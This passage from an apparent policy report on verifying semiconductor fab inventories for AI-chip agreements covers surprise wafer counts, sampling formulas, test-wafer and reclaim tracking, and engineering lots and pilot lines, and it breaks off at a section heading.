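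Furnaces would be a convenient place to hide wafers. The 882 wafers from a 1% diversion would fit into nine furnaces that hold 100 each. An operator with enough warning could load the wafers, start a harmless program and declare the furnaces idle or under repair. Inspectors would therefore have to include idle machines in the count. They should note which furnaces are closed when they arrive and see each one open, which should take no more than a day or so if runs last hours.

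The manual racks need close attention even though they hold few wafers, because a person can easily pick up a carrier there and there may be no automatic reader nearby. They are also a natural place to keep lots on hold.

### What a stop would cost

The example fab finishes about 960 wafers a day. If each sells for $15,000, a plausible price for an advanced process, a one-day stop delays or loses about $14 million in sales. Restarting also takes time because engineers have to confirm that the machines still perform as before.

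Emptying the line, the equivalent of a complete clean-out, would be far worse. The fab would have to stop starting new wafers and wait three months for the last ones to finish. After it restarted, another three months would pass before any wafers came out. It would lose a quarter's output, or 86,400 wafers worth $1.3 billion at the same price. No company would accept that loss every year, and governments that depended on the chips wouldn't ask for it.

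Even a short stop can spoil wafers that must reach their next step within hours. Freshly cleaned silicon, for example, grows a thin layer of oxide in air, and exposed metal can corrode. If one lot in twenty is waiting under such a time limit when the fab stops, about 4,400 wafers are at risk, more than a 1% diversion would remove in a year. Inspectors therefore also have reason to avoid a stop, because the fab would then report a large, credible scrap loss that could conceal stolen wafers.

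### A list that the operator can't revise

A surprise inspection achieves little if the operator can edit the records while inspectors put on their cleanroom suits. An operator with 35 hidden carriers could add them to the database in a few minutes and explain them as late entries. So the list of carriers has to be final before the operator learns of the inspection.

Nuclear inspectors solve this with a "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer into which the operator enters a declaration every day. Inspectors arrive at random times, open the mailbox and check that day's declaration. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes a six-month trial of this method in 1993 at a Westinghouse fuel factory in the United States. Staff declared incoming uranium cylinders and finished fuel assemblies daily. Inspectors made eight unannounced visits, most of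 them straight after traveling from Canada, where the IAEA has a regional office.

The operator also has to keep declared items on site for an agreed time, or they might leave before any inspection. Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, calculated this holding time for uranium cylinders at a centrifuge enrichment plant. To give inspectors the detection rate they wanted, the plant would have to hold cylinders for 32 days with six random inspections a year, or 11 days with 18 inspections. Boyer and colleagues thought 10 to 14 inspections a year would suit both sides.

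A fab has an advantage here because its process already holds every wafer for about three months. No extra waiting is necessary to give inspectors a chance of finding one. Boyer and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that at least one of *r* random inspections takes place while something undeclared is present:

P = 1 − (1 − T/T₀)ʳ

T is the number of days the undeclared items are present, and T₀ is the number of days they could be. In the enrichment plant example, the items would be present for 19 of 351 days, so the IAEA would need 13 inspections for an even chance that at least one happened while they were there. A single batch of hidden wafers would be in the example fab for a quarter of the year. Four random counts would give a 68% chance that at least one happened during that time, and ten would give 94%. If each count had a 95% chance of finding the batch when it was there,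 the overall chances of finding it would be about 66% and 93%. Hidden production that ran continuously would always be present, so any count could find it.

This assumes that wafers can't leave between the announcement of an inspection and the count. At centrifuge plants, operators agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours, and Boyer and colleagues suggested using cameras to watch for the removal of cylinders in the meantime. Two hours is plenty of time to wheel 35 wafer carriers, weighing about 330 kg in total, to a van or across a bridge to another fab. Cameras at the fab's exits would have to run continuously or start before the announcement. If two fabs are connected, inspectors could copy another IAEA practice and visit both at once, so that no one can move wafers from one to the other between counts.

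### A count without a stop

The following procedure adapts these methods to the example fab. Every hour, the fab's MES produces a list of all carriers, their locations, and the code of the wafer in each slot. The operator sends inspectors a digital fingerprint of the list, a short string of characters that would no longer match the list if anyone altered it. The list stays in the fab until a count. When inspectors arrive, they use the list that matches the latest fingerprint.

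| Stage | What the fab does | What inspectors do |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Pauses starts, scrap entries, splits, merges and corrections, but keeps processing wafers | Match the list to its fingerprint and watch the exits |
| First hour | Reports every carrier that its automatic readers detect | Look for carriers that are missing, unlisted or apparently in two places |
| Next three hours | Brings selected carriers to a secure area as they become free | Choose carriers at random, confirm where they are and seal them |
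| Rest of the day | Runs the selected carriers through the sorters | Compare the code on each wafer with the list |
| Up to two days | Unloads machines that were busy or closed at the start | Check the wafers that come out |

The machines keep running during the count, but the fab pauses transactions that change a lot's wafer count or identity. If a robot breaks a wafer during the count, staff keep the pieces and record the break afterward. Carriers keep moving, and a new log records their moves so that inspectors can trace a carrier from its listed location to its current one. A four-hour pause delays about 170 wafer starts.

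Automatic readers can cover nearly every carrier within an hour, but the operator owns them and could make them skip certain tags. A full reading is most useful for catching duplicate carrier numbers. If a hidden carrier has the same number as a declared one, an inspector who sees only the hidden carrier might accept it, but a reading of the whole fab should show the number in two places. The IAEA's 2015 guide similarly tells inventory teams to look for altered bar codes.

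The sorters' check of wafer marks is stronger evidence. In Wang and colleagues' system, staff or software can add this check to any lot's route as a temporary detour, without warning. Fabs could therefore handle an inspector's request with a system they have for their own purposes, though inspectors would need to test the sorter with wafers whose codes they already knew.

Some selected lots will be under a time limit and can't go to a sorter immediately. Inspectors could watch them go through the next step and have them sent to the sorter afterward. The operator might claim a time limit for every awkward carrier, so the list should include these limits before inspectors choose from it.

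Inspectors will find errors, most of which need not be suspicious. They can find a wafer that is in the wrong slot or carrier by searching the list for its code, whereas an undeclared wafer won't be on the list at all. *Nuclear Security Objectives of an NMAC System*, a Los Alamos training course (West, 2018), recommends searching nearby for a missing item and checking for unrecorded movements. If that fails, staff count everything in the area and, if necessary, the whole plant. A fab could do the same for a missing carrier.

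### How many carriers?

Inspectors could open every carrier, given enough time. If the fab has six sorters and each needs five minutes per carrier, reading all 3,528 would take about 49 hours, but the fab needs its sorters for other work. Reading a random sample would be much quicker.

The IAEA calculates the size of a sample with this formula, rounding up:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items, D is the number that are false and β is the chance of missing all of them. The formula assumes that inspectors recognize a false item whenever they check one. Suppose that 35 undeclared carriers are hidden among the 3,528 declared ones. N is then 3,563, D is 35, and for a 95% chance of detection β is 0.05:

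n = 3,563 × (1 − 0.05^(1/35)) = 3,563 × 0.082 ≈ 293

To be likely to find at least one of 35 hidden carriers, inspectors have to check about 290 carriers, or one in twelve, which would take six sorters about four hours. Each hidden carrier then has roughly an eleven-in-twelve chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all 35 is (11/12)^35, or about one in twenty.

The next table gives the sample size for other cases. The IAEA's low, medium and high verification levels correspond to 20%, 50% and 90%, so 95% is stricter than its usual practice.

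| Undeclared carriers | Sample for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70 | 227 | 293 |
| 7 | 334 | 991 | 1,231 |
| 1 | 1,765 | 3,177 | 3,353 |

Sampling works well against a steady 1% diversion. The required sample hardly grows with the size of the fab, and a plant twice as large that hid 1% of its carriers would need a sample of about 300. Sampling works badly against the diversion of a single carrier, because inspectors would have to open nearly all the carriers to be reasonably sure of finding it.

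An operator might put hidden wafers into declared carriers instead of using undeclared ones. The fab starts 1,200 lots a month, and if each lot keeps its own carrier for three months, the line has 3,600 carriers with 90,000 slots. Scrap leaves about 1,800 of these slots empty, twice as many as the hidden wafers need. Inspectors who read only the carriers' tags would not detect the hidden wafers.

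Spreading the 882 hidden wafers across 882 carriers is a poor strategy if inspectors open carriers. Almost a quarter of all carriers would contain a hidden wafer, so inspectors who open about a dozen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Once a sorter is in use, it is safer for the evader to put the hidden wafers in undeclared carriers, 25 in each.

### Starting from the floor

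All of this depends on inspectors choosing from a set that includes the hidden carriers. If they choose from the operator's list, they can't select a hidden one. Inspectors could find all 3,528 listed carriers in the right places, open every one and match every wafer, and still miss the 35 hidden carriers sitting on a shelf.

To find undeclared wafers, inspectors have to pick carriers they can see on the floor and look for them on the list. This check can't find listed carriers that have left the building. To find those, inspectors have to pick entries from the list and ask to see the carriers. They need both samples, each of about 290 carriers, for a 95% chance of detecting 35 extra carriers and the same chance of detecting 35 missing ones. The sorter work for both samples takes about eight hours.

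An inspector who picks carriers while walking the floor will choose ones that are easy to reach, and the operator will put the hidden ones somewhere else. It is better to number every shelf, loading port, vehicle and rack position where a carrier can be, then choose among those positions at random. If the example fab has 7,000 of them, inspectors can draw 575 and check each one. About half will be empty, which is quick to confirm, and the rest will provide the 290 or so carriers.

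Inspectors must not rely on the operator alone for the list of places. They could compile it from building plans and a walk through the fab, and repeat the walk when the layout changes. They would also have to search places where no carrier should be, because a shelf in an unlisted storeroom has no number and so can't be drawn for inspection.

The sample should also include carriers declared empty. Wafers make up about a third of a full carrier's weight, so inspectors could identify a full one by weighing it, without opening it.

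### What financial auditors do

Auditors already watch companies count partly finished wafers, because the wafers are an asset in the companies' accounts. The international standard, ISA 501, requires an auditor to attend the physical count if inventory is a material part of the accounts, unless attendance is impracticable. Inconvenience and cost are not sufficient excuses. The auditor evaluates the company's instructions, watches staff follow them, inspects the goods and makes test counts. The standard's guidance describes tracing items from the records to the goods and from the goods to the records.

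A company doesn't have to stop production for an inventory count. Under the American standard, AS 2510, if a company keeps good continuous records and compares them with physical counts from time to time, the auditor can observe counts during the year or after it ends. A company with reliable controls or statistical sampling may not even need to count every item annually. An advanced fab with a well-run MES seems well suited to this approach, with staff counting a few areas at a time. Neither standard has special rules for wafers, though, and there is little public evidence of how auditors test wafer inventories in practice.

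The existing audits would be a weak substitute for an inspection. Managers who want to improve a company's reported results are usually tempted to overstate inventory, since that tends to raise profits. Auditors therefore have good reason to pick entries from the inventory list and check that the goods exist. That check could miss wafers that an operator hiding AI chips has left off the list. Auditors also concentrate on errors large enough to influence investors, and 1% of one fab's unfinished wafers would rarely be that large. The company also pays the auditor and normally knows the date of the count.

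Even so, the audits show that outsiders can test an inventory without learning how to make the product. A company that already counts its wafers for an auditor will also have procedures in writing that inspectors could start from.

### Disruption and secrecy

Companies will object that inspections slow production. The IAEA acknowledges in its guidance that restricting movements during an inspection can harm a plant's operations, and for reprocessing plants it lists less frequent inspections at shorter notice among the ways to reduce the burden on operators. At the example fab, the disruption seems tolerable. If both samples together delay 580 carriers by half a day each, the average delay across the line is about two hours, compared with a cycle time of 90 days. Four counts a year, each with a four-hour pause in starts, would reduce starts by at most 670 wafers, or 0.2% of the annual total,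 and the fab could probably make up some of them. These estimates assume that sorters have spare time and that extra handling breaks almost no wafers, so inspections should be tried at a working fab before any treaty sets a schedule.

Secrecy may be the harder objection. The full list would reveal a foundry's customers, the size of their orders and perhaps how far a new process has progressed. An expert could learn even more by walking past the machines. Fingerprints keep the lists inside the fab except during a count, and code names could replace the names of customers and products. Inspectors could read the list on a computer that never leaves the building, and they don't need the machines' recipes.

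Centrifuge plants had a similar problem, since their designs are commercially valuable and useful for making bombs. According to Boyer and colleagues, the inspectorates and the countries with the technology took two and a half years, until March 1983, to agree on rules for limited, unannounced access to the centrifuge halls. The IAEA needs a state's agreement before it can assign a particular inspector to that state, which gives governments some protection against experts they don't trust. A fab has more customers with secrets to protect than a centrifuge plant, so negotiators would probably need at least as long to agree on rules for fabs.

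## What about wafers used only to test the machines?

An inspector who opens a carrier in a fab may find wafers that aren't meant for sale. Engineers run these through a machine before trusting it with product wafers, to check that it still deposits the right thickness of film, etches at the right speed and doesn't shed particles. Fabs call them non-product wafers or, less formally, test wafers. The example fab's account has a separate ledger for them, which is much harder to keep than the product ledger because test wafers can be reused many times for different purposes and often leave the site along the way, while product wafers go down the line only once.

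### What test wafers do

| Kind | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Monitor wafer | Goes through a process step so that engineers can measure the result, such as the thickness of a film or the number of stray particles |
| Dummy wafer | Fills an empty position, for example in a furnace, so that heat and gas reach the product wafers evenly |
| Conditioning wafer | Runs through a machine after cleaning or a pause, until conditions in the chamber settle |
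| Qualification wafer | Belongs to a set that shows whether a machine is fit to work on product wafers |

The categories overlap, since a qualification lot can contain all the other kinds. Cortez (2024), in *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing*, describes how a fab assembles one. A sorter collects wafers from several carriers, each holding a single type. The fab measures the wafers, runs the process it wants to check and measures them again. The sorter then moves each wafer to a carrier according to its type and measurements. The lot exists only for that one check, so the lot number is little help in following a wafer over time.

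### One wafer, counted many times

When a carrier of used test wafers is full, the fab may reuse them immediately. If they have picked up a film, the fab can strip it in its own chemical baths, a step fabs call recycling. It can also downgrade them, because a wafer that is no longer good enough for a demanding process can still test a less demanding one (Ozelkan and Cakanyildirim, *Test wafer management for semiconductor manufacturing*, 2006). Fabs also need to reassign wafers even after they have started on another route, according to Semiconductor Digest's *ISMI targets non-product wafer reduction* (2008).

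Many wafers eventually go to a reclaim firm, which restores the surface. *The move to 300-mm wafers* (Jensch and Thomson, 1998) describes the steps. The firm sorts the wafers by the films on them, strips off all films and patterns with chemicals, and sorts the bare wafers by thickness. It then polishes, cleans and inspects them before sending them back. Polishing makes a wafer thinner, so its original thickness limits how many times it can be reclaimed.

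Few figures have been published on the number of reclaim cycles. GINECHIP, which sells reclaim services, gives three to five as typical, and other firms may achieve more. A technical sheet from Japan's Ministry of the Environment describes a method that removes less silicon, so each wafer lasts for more cycles. The reclaim firm Seiren offers a chemical treatment without polishing for wafers with little surface damage, and this leaves their thickness unchanged. Recycling inside the fab adds further uses. Ke, Chen and colleagues (2020) worked on maximizing the reuse of nitride test wafers in *Advanced Inspection Methodology for the Maximum Extension of Nitride Test Wafer Recycling*.

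Suppose a fab uses a new wafer as a monitor in two qualification lots, then strips it and uses it in a third. The fab then uses it as a dummy in 20 furnace runs, sends it out for reclaim, and puts it in a fourth qualification lot when it comes back.

| What the fab counts | Total for this wafer |
|---|---|
| New wafers bought | 1 |
| Deliveries at the loading dock | 2 |
| Qualification lots | 4 |
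| Runs through a machine, leaving out measurement and cleaning | 24 |
| Wafers in carriers, on a day when it is in the furnace | 0 |

All of these totals are correct, but if one fab reports deliveries and another reports purchases, their figures for "test wafers" will not be comparable. The zero is a particular problem for a physical count. Some dummy wafers are stored inside a machine between runs, so a scan of every carrier in the building would miss them.

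### How many are there?

Jensch and Thomson put usage in 1998 at from one test wafer for every six product wafers to three test wafers for every product wafer. Companies with more valuable products tended to use more. 爱集微's *【芯观点】代工扩产、硅片涨价 再生晶圆量价齐升国产化加速*, an article from the Chinese trade press, cites market data that show usage rising as processes become finer. The industry names each process generation after a length in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. At 65 nm, a foundry needs six test wafers for every ten product wafers, and at 28 nm and below it needs 15 to 20 for every ten.

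Recent figures for advanced fabs come from Phoenix Silicon International, a Taiwanese reclaim firm. In January, the company said that chip makers use more than two reclaimed wafers for each 3 nm or 5 nm wafer they produce (Taipei Times, 2025). By October, it put the figure at two for 3 nm and about 2.7 for 2 nm (Taipei Times, 2025). The next table applies the various ratios to the example fab's 30,000 monthly starts. The last column shows how large an error in the test-wafer count would equal 300 wafers, the yardstick of 1% of product starts.

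| Ratio of test wafers to product wafers | Where it applies | Test wafers a month | Error equal to 300 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Low end of the range in 1998 | 5,000 | 6% |
| 0.6 to 1 | 65 nm | 18,000 | 1.7% |
| 1.5–2 to 1 | 28 nm and below | 45,000–60,000 | 0.5–0.7% |
| 2 to 1 | 3 nm, 2025 | 60,000 | 0.5% |
| 2.7 to 1 | 2 nm, 2025 | 81,000 | 0.4% |
| 3 to 1 | High end of the range in 1998 | 90,000 | 0.3% |

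With one test wafer for every six product wafers, a 6% error in the test-wafer count would be as large as the 1% benchmark. Keeping the error below 6% is already demanding when staff move the wafers by hand. With 2.7 test wafers for every product wafer, the fab would have to count its test wafers to within 0.4%.

Phoenix has an interest in a high ratio because it used the figure to explain its expansion to investors. But it has also spent money on that expansion. The Taipei Times (2023) reported a capacity of 390,000 reclaimed wafers a month in July 2023. The Taipei Times (2025) reported output of 650,000 a month in 2024, with 850,000 expected in 2025 and a capacity of 1.2 million planned for 2026. Phoenix says that 70% to 75% of its wafers go to processes of 5 nm or finer. At two reclaimed wafers per product wafer, that share of its 2025 output would supply about 300,000 advanced wafers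 a month, or ten fabs the size of the example. The ratio therefore seems believable, at least as a rough figure.

It also shows that the example fab's balance sheet is too simple for a 2 nm plant. The sheet sends 6,000 blanks a month to the non-product ledger and then straight to scrap, as if each wafer were used only once. Suppose the fab receives 81,000 reclaimed wafers a month and each wafer can be reclaimed four times. The fab would then have to buy about 20,000 new test wafers a month to replace the ones that wear out. If a trip to the reclaim firm takes a month, around 81,000 of the fab's wafers are off site at any moment, almost as many as the 88,200 product wafers on its line.

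There are also many test wafers inside the building. *Single Wafer Management for Non Productive Wafers NPW* (Zaugg, 2008) cites analyses by chip makers in which non-product wafers made up more than half of work in process, and their carriers could be only 40% full on average. At the example fab, this would mean at least 44,100 test wafers in about 4,400 carriers, more carriers than the product wafers need. Fabmatics, a German maker of automation equipment, says that test wafers often make up 25% to 50% of all the wafers in a fab, or between 29,400 and 88,200 here. Zaugg also worked for an equipment firm, and both firms had storage systems to sell. Even if the true number were half as large, inspectors would still need to account for these wafers.

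### Tracking by sticky note

Semiconductor Digest's 2008 article reports on a working group at the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative (ISMI), a consortium of chip makers. The group found that modern fabs moved product wafers automatically and tracked them closely, often individually. Staff moved non-product wafers by hand, with "only minimal tracking". The article describes a future in which electronic notes replace the sticky notes on wafer carriers. Zaugg wrote in the same year that the consumption of non-product wafers was often not under control.

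The ISMI group wanted to save money, but its requirements would suit an inspector almost as well:

- Every non-product wafer carries an identifier that people and machines can read, and keeps it for life.
- The software that tracks product wafers also tracks these, including dummies stored inside machines. It records each wafer's history, its thickness and how often the fab or a reclaim firm has restored it.
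- The reclaim firm shares its data with the fab and marks each wafer again with the same identifier in the same place.
- Rules in the software govern sorting, downgrading and contamination, and limit where a wafer can go next.
- The automated transport system carries non-product wafers like any others, so that nobody has to move them or type in their data by hand.
- The fab can produce the same reports for them as for product wafers, along with their recycling history and the number not in use.

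Fabs have closed part of the gap since then. Cortez, who works for the software firm Critical Manufacturing, wrote in 2024 that an MES must support creating qualification lots and then send the wafers for reuse, recycling or reclaim, based partly on recycling counters. But the guide describes what the firm's product should do, which may be more than most fabs have installed.

Fabmatics sells an automated store that assembles and breaks up test-wafer lots. The company wrote in its announcement that handling these wafers "has long remained a manual process", and it promises a complete history of every wafer. However, a trade-fair listing from the German Pavilion describes wafer identification as optional, and Beckhoff, which supplies the control system, mentions radio tags that identify the cassettes. Without the option, the store could identify each cassette but would rely on the fab's database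 to identify the wafers inside.

The clearest recent evidence concerns wafers that leave the fab. Bhatnagar, Raman and colleagues (2026), students at the National University of Singapore, worked with the memory-chip maker Micron on wafers that it sends to five reclaim firms. They found that Micron had no automated system for tracking these wafers, assigned them to firms at random, and could not tell which firm restored which type best. Their solution was to have Micron's software tag each wafer with its category and destination, and to have staff keep each combination in its own labeled containers and cages. The reclaim firms now send back data on the wafers' marks for a dashboard that updates monthly.

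These changes would help an inspector considerably, because wafer accounting requires a list of marks from the reclaim firm. But the students designed the system to recover more usable wafers, and it has gaps that matter more to a verifier than to Micron. It excludes wafers with copper on them, for lack of resources. The students also want the firms to reduce what they call hidden fail wafers, presumably wafers that turn out to be unusable without appearing as failures in the data. Their work covers one company, and others may do better. Still, it suggests that in 2026 a leading chip maker could have precise records of its product wafers but no automated record of where each test wafer had gone.

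### Why this ledger is the weak one

An operator who wants to make undeclared chips needs blank wafers that won't be missed. Test wafers are an obvious source because a fab has good reason to buy many of them and wear them out. According to Semiconductor Digest, their quality is almost the same as that of production wafers. If 300 of them a month were used to make AI chips, the silicon supplier's receipts would be genuine and the ledger for blanks would balance, so the operator would only have to explain why 300 test wafers had worn out.

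The similarity in quality has limits. According to the article from 爱集微, test wafers usually come from the ends of the silicon crystal, where quality is lower, and cost $50 to $70 when a product wafer costs about $100. Reclaimed wafers are often thinner than new ones. Advanced logic chips may also need epitaxial wafers, which have an extra layer of crystal grown on the surface. SEMI says strong demand for these helped silicon shipments grow in 2025. A commercial foundry would not risk a customer's order on a low-quality wafer, but an evader might accept a low die yield because 300 wafers a month would still provide tens of thousands of good dies a year.

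An operator could also blame missing wafers on reclaim. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Expected to Grow to $562 Million by 2019* (2018) describes how firms struggled with yields from repeatedly reclaimed wafers, so some losses are normal. Seiren charges for the good wafers it finishes, so both sides have more reason to count the wafers that come back than the wafers sent out. If the example fab sends 81,000 wafers a month and the reclaim firm rejects 5%, then 4,050 don't return. Falsely reporting another 300 as rejects would raise the rate to 5.4%, which would probably not stand out.

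Finished wafers could also leave the fab in shipments to the reclaim firm. Tens of thousands of wafers go out for reclaim every month, and the firm first strips off whatever is on them. If someone diverted a wafer with working chips from one of these containers, they could put a bare wafer in its place, and the bare wafer would show no sign of the swap.

### Rules that would tighten it

A permanent identifier that stayed with each wafer for life would help most. The imaginary wafer above would then count as one wafer however many times the fab used it, and each delivery from the reclaim firm would match an earlier shipment. The ISMI group's version has a loophole, because a reclaim firm that can't read a mark may apply another as the chip maker instructs. An agreement would be safer if it treated wafers with unreadable marks as scrap. If that happened to 1% of the 81,000 wafers, the fab would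 lose 810 a month, worth about $81,000 even at the price of new product wafers. That is less than the price of six finished wafers at $15,000 each.

The same software should record test wafers and product wafers. Downgrading a wafer would then be an entry that changes its permitted uses but not its code. The software could also prevent wafers in the non-product ledger from ever moving to the product ledger or leaving as finished wafers. ITRS's *Factory Integration* (2003), an industry roadmap, already discussed chips with 30 or more patterned layers, whereas a test wafer should rarely need more than a few. The software could therefore flag any test wafer that had visited lithography machines dozens of times, since that history would require an explanation.

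The accounting would have to cover reclaim firms. Each would report the codes of the wafers it received, returned, rejected and still had in stock, and inspectors would compare its list with the fab's. The firms would store rejected wafers until inspectors had seen them. This seems feasible because there are few such firms. SEMI's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Logs Second Year of Strong Growth* (2019) counted 22, with nine in Japan, seven elsewhere in Asia and the Pacific, and six in North America and Europe. An agreement would need the cooperation of their host governments, since a wafer may cross a border to be polished.

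Some chip makers reclaim their own test wafers. Chamness's *Silicon Reclaim Wafer Market Forecast* reports that TSMC took a significant part of its reclaim in-house in 2015. If the reclaim plant is on the fab's site, fewer wafers go through the gate, but the operator controls the records at both the fab and the reclaim plant. Inspectors would have to put scanners at the reclaim plant's entrance and exit, as they would for any other separate building.

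Records alone can't show that a wafer declared as a monitor carries no circuit, so someone has to look at it. A wafer with a single even film looks very different from one with a grid of dies. The best time to look is just before reclaim, which removes the evidence. Micron's categories include patterned test wafers, so banning all patterns would be too strict, and inspectors would have to compare the size and layout of each pattern with what the fab had declared. They should pay special attention to wafers with copper, the category missing from the students' system, because copper forms much of the wiring in advanced processors. An opaque film could hide a circuit, so inspectors would also need the right to have a few wafers stripped one layer at a time.

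Measuring wafer thickness would help catch substitutions. If the ledger shows that a wafer has been polished four times but it is as thick as a new one, it is probably new. The test doesn't work for wafers that have only been treated chemically, so the ledger should record which method the firm used.

Checking a random sample this way would not take long. Suppose the 882 hidden wafers on the example fab's line are disguised as test wafers and packed ten to a carrier like the real ones. They would occupy about 88 of the 4,410 carriers, and inspectors would have to open 148 carriers for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden wafer. If the operator packed them 25 to a carrier, the sample would rise to about 360, although full carriers would look odd among so many partly empty ones. Six sorters could check the smaller sample in about two hours and the larger one in five.

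The ledger also needs a rule for scrapped product wafers that are reused. TSMC and its suppliers have developed a way to turn them into dummy dies, blank pieces of silicon that strengthen the packages of large processors. The suppliers screen, grind, clean and inspect the wafers, and TSMC expected three of its packaging plants to be using the reclaimed silicon by December 2025. TSMC puts the benefit at NT$746 million a year, so it would probably object if inspectors insisted on crushing every scrapped wafer. Grinding off the circuits would be an acceptable substitute, as long as inspectors scanned the codes and watched the wafers go into the grinder.

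## How should development runs, pilot lines and shared wafers be counted?

Some engineering wafers go through every step that a product wafer does, so they can yield working chips, which a test wafer should never do. The example fab finishes 300 engineering wafers a month, equal to 1% of its product starts. If an agreement counted only wafers meant for sale, the fab could print AI dies on its engineering wafers and get about 108,000 good dies a year without making a false entry.

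### What engineering lots are for

Fabs seldom keep separate machines for experiments because the machines cost too much. *Prioritising production and engineering lots in wafer fabrication facilities* (Crist and Uzsoy, 2011) reports that most fabs run production and engineering lots on the same equipment, and that dividing capacity between the two often causes disputes.

Fabs run engineering lots to develop a new process, make the first copies of a new design, find out why dies fail, or show that a machine is ready for production. In *Integrated Planning of Production and Engineering Activities in Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Ziarnetzky, Mönch and colleagues (2019) built a computer model in which four types of engineering lot together make up 10% of the lots in process.

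| Purpose of the lot | Steps it goes through | Share of lots in process |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a product | All of them | 3% |
| Develop the technology for the metal wiring | Selected steps | 5% |
| Check that a machine works | Those before the second visit to lithography | 1% |
| Test a newly installed machine | Those before the second visit to lithography | 1% |

Only the product development lots can become finished chips. Engineering lots in the model are smaller than production lots, so they make up only about 5% of the wafers, and those on the full route make up 1.6%. These figures come from settings chosen for a simulation, not from measurements of a real fab. The lot types would still be useful to inspectors, because a lot that is supposed to stop at its second lithography step should not reach its thirtieth.

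Many engineering lots are split experiments, in which groups of wafers from one lot get different treatment. In Cortez's example of a 25-wafer lot, six wafers get a different mask, the patterned plate whose image the machine projects onto the wafer, at the first lithography step. Other wafers later leave the lot for good and follow another route. The software can put a group on hold and record "experiment" as the reason, and it keeps a history for each wafer so that engineers can compare the results.

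Development lots leave irregular records. According to FabTime, they may contain a single wafer, lose many wafers at first, and go through frequent holds, splits and merges. Fabs often process them ahead of other lots. Most have no customer order, so inspectors can't compare the number finished with the number ordered.

In *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (1999), Rastogi studied Intel's D2 development fab in California and divided its experiments into three phases. The next table gives the sizes of lots arriving at lithography, which Rastogi took from the fab's database for a simulation. The averages in the last column are calculated from Rastogi's distributions.

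| Phase | Lots with one wafer | Full lots of 25 | Average wafers per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining a new process | 40% | 20% | 11 |
| Preparing it for high volumes | 10% | 25% | 16 |
| Adjusting a process already in production | 10% | 50% | 19 |
| Ordinary production | 10% | 75% | 22 |

Even production has some single-wafer lots, because fabs send one wafer ahead to check a machine's settings. The figures are old, but the pattern probably still holds. The closer a process is to production, the more its experiments look like production. An operator who wanted to pass off product lots as engineering lots would therefore call them adjustments to an existing process. Inspectors could look for engineering lots that start with 25 wafers, follow the standard route and never split.

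### How much of a fab's work is development?

Ziarnetzky and colleagues cite older studies in which engineering lots took up to 30% of a fab's capacity. Their share of wafer starts was probably smaller, because an engineering lot usually occupies a machine for longer than a production lot. If every wafer needed the same machine time, a fab that used 70% of its capacity to start 30,000 product wafers could start nearly 12,900 engineering wafers with the rest. An extra 300 engineering wafers would be a 2.3% increase, which inspectors might overlook. At the example fab, which starts 1,000 engineering wafers, the same 300 would be a 30% increase.

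The share of wafer starts used for experiments should be highest while a fab is ramping up a new process. *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (Terwiesch and Bohn, 2001) explains that experiments use machines that could be making new chips, which sell for the most, but that lessons learned early improve everything the fab makes afterward.

Manda and Uzsoy (2019), in *Optimzing Engineering and Production Lots During Product Transitions in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, put numbers on this for an imaginary factory with one machine. A new product at first causes a stoppage every 10 lots, and with experience this improves toward one every 50:

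Q = 10 + 40 × (1 − e^−(αP + βE))

Q is the average number of lots between stoppages, P is the number of production lots of the new product finished so far, and E is the number of engineering lots. The constants α and β measure how much the factory learns from each production lot and each engineering lot, respectively. In one experiment α is 0.0001 and β is 0.004, so the factory learns 40 times as much from an engineering lot. Running 250 engineering lots would then raise Q from 10 to about 35. The same increase from production alone would take 10,000 lots, or two years of full demand in the model.

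An engineering lot also occupies the machine for 800 minutes, compared with 80 for a production lot, and earns no revenue. The most profitable ten-quarter plan that Manda and Uzsoy's program found included engineering lots early on but none in the last five quarters. When they reduced β so that an engineering lot produced only ten times as much learning as a production lot, the program scheduled almost none, since each one also took ten times as long.

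A real fab makes many products and continually refines its processes, so its engineering starts won't fall to zero. But inspectors could reasonably expect them to decline as a process matures. If they stayed high for years with no new process or design to explain them, inspectors would have grounds to examine the finished wafers.

Unused capacity is weaker evidence of hidden production during a ramp than at other times. Kalir and Rozen (2018), in *Optimizing Starts for Capacity, Velocity, and Output During the Ramp-Up Period*, show that a fab can finish more wafers by starting fewer. In their example, the first year's output is highest when the fab starts 80% of what its slowest group of machines could handle, because a less crowded line finishes wafers sooner. An honest operator might therefore leave a fifth of that capacity idle.

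### Do pilot lines matter?

A pilot line is a small fab, or part of a larger one, where engineers prepare a process for full-scale production. Some pilot lines also make chips for sale. Intel's D2 developed processes for the company's other plants, but it also made Pentium II processors for sale when Rastogi worked there. Three-quarters of the people in the fab did production work. Production gave the engineers realistic conditions for their experiments and kept the cost per wafer down. An exemption for "development fabs" would have covered D2's commercial production as well as its development work.

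Public research centers run pilot lines too. Europractice, a service that gives universities and companies access to chip makers, sells places on some of them. In its *Schedules 2025* (2025), the runs at imec, a Belgian center, are for optical chips and gallium nitride power electronics. Those at IHP, a German institute, mostly use a 130 nm process suited to radio chips. None of these would make a competitive AI processor. But imec also researches the most advanced logic, and a line that can make such logic could make AI dies.

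The table below shows what pilot lines of various sizes could produce in a year if they made only AI dies. It assumes 60 dies per wafer and no scrap. The 10% die yield is a guess at what an immature process might achieve.

| Wafers started a month | Compared with the example fab | Good dies at 50% yield | Good dies at 10% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3% | 36,000 | 7,200 |
| 300 | 1% | 108,000 | 21,600 |
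| 1,000 | 3.3% | 360,000 | 72,000 |
| 3,000 | 10% | 1,080,000 | 216,000 |

A line that starts a few hundred wafers a month is therefore large enough to matter against the 1% benchmark if its process works well. A line that starts 1,000 would exceed the benchmark at any die yield above 15%. Genuine research produces far fewer chips because most experimental wafers never finish processing, but an agreement has to account for what the machines could make if a government switched them to production.

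### Many customers on one wafer

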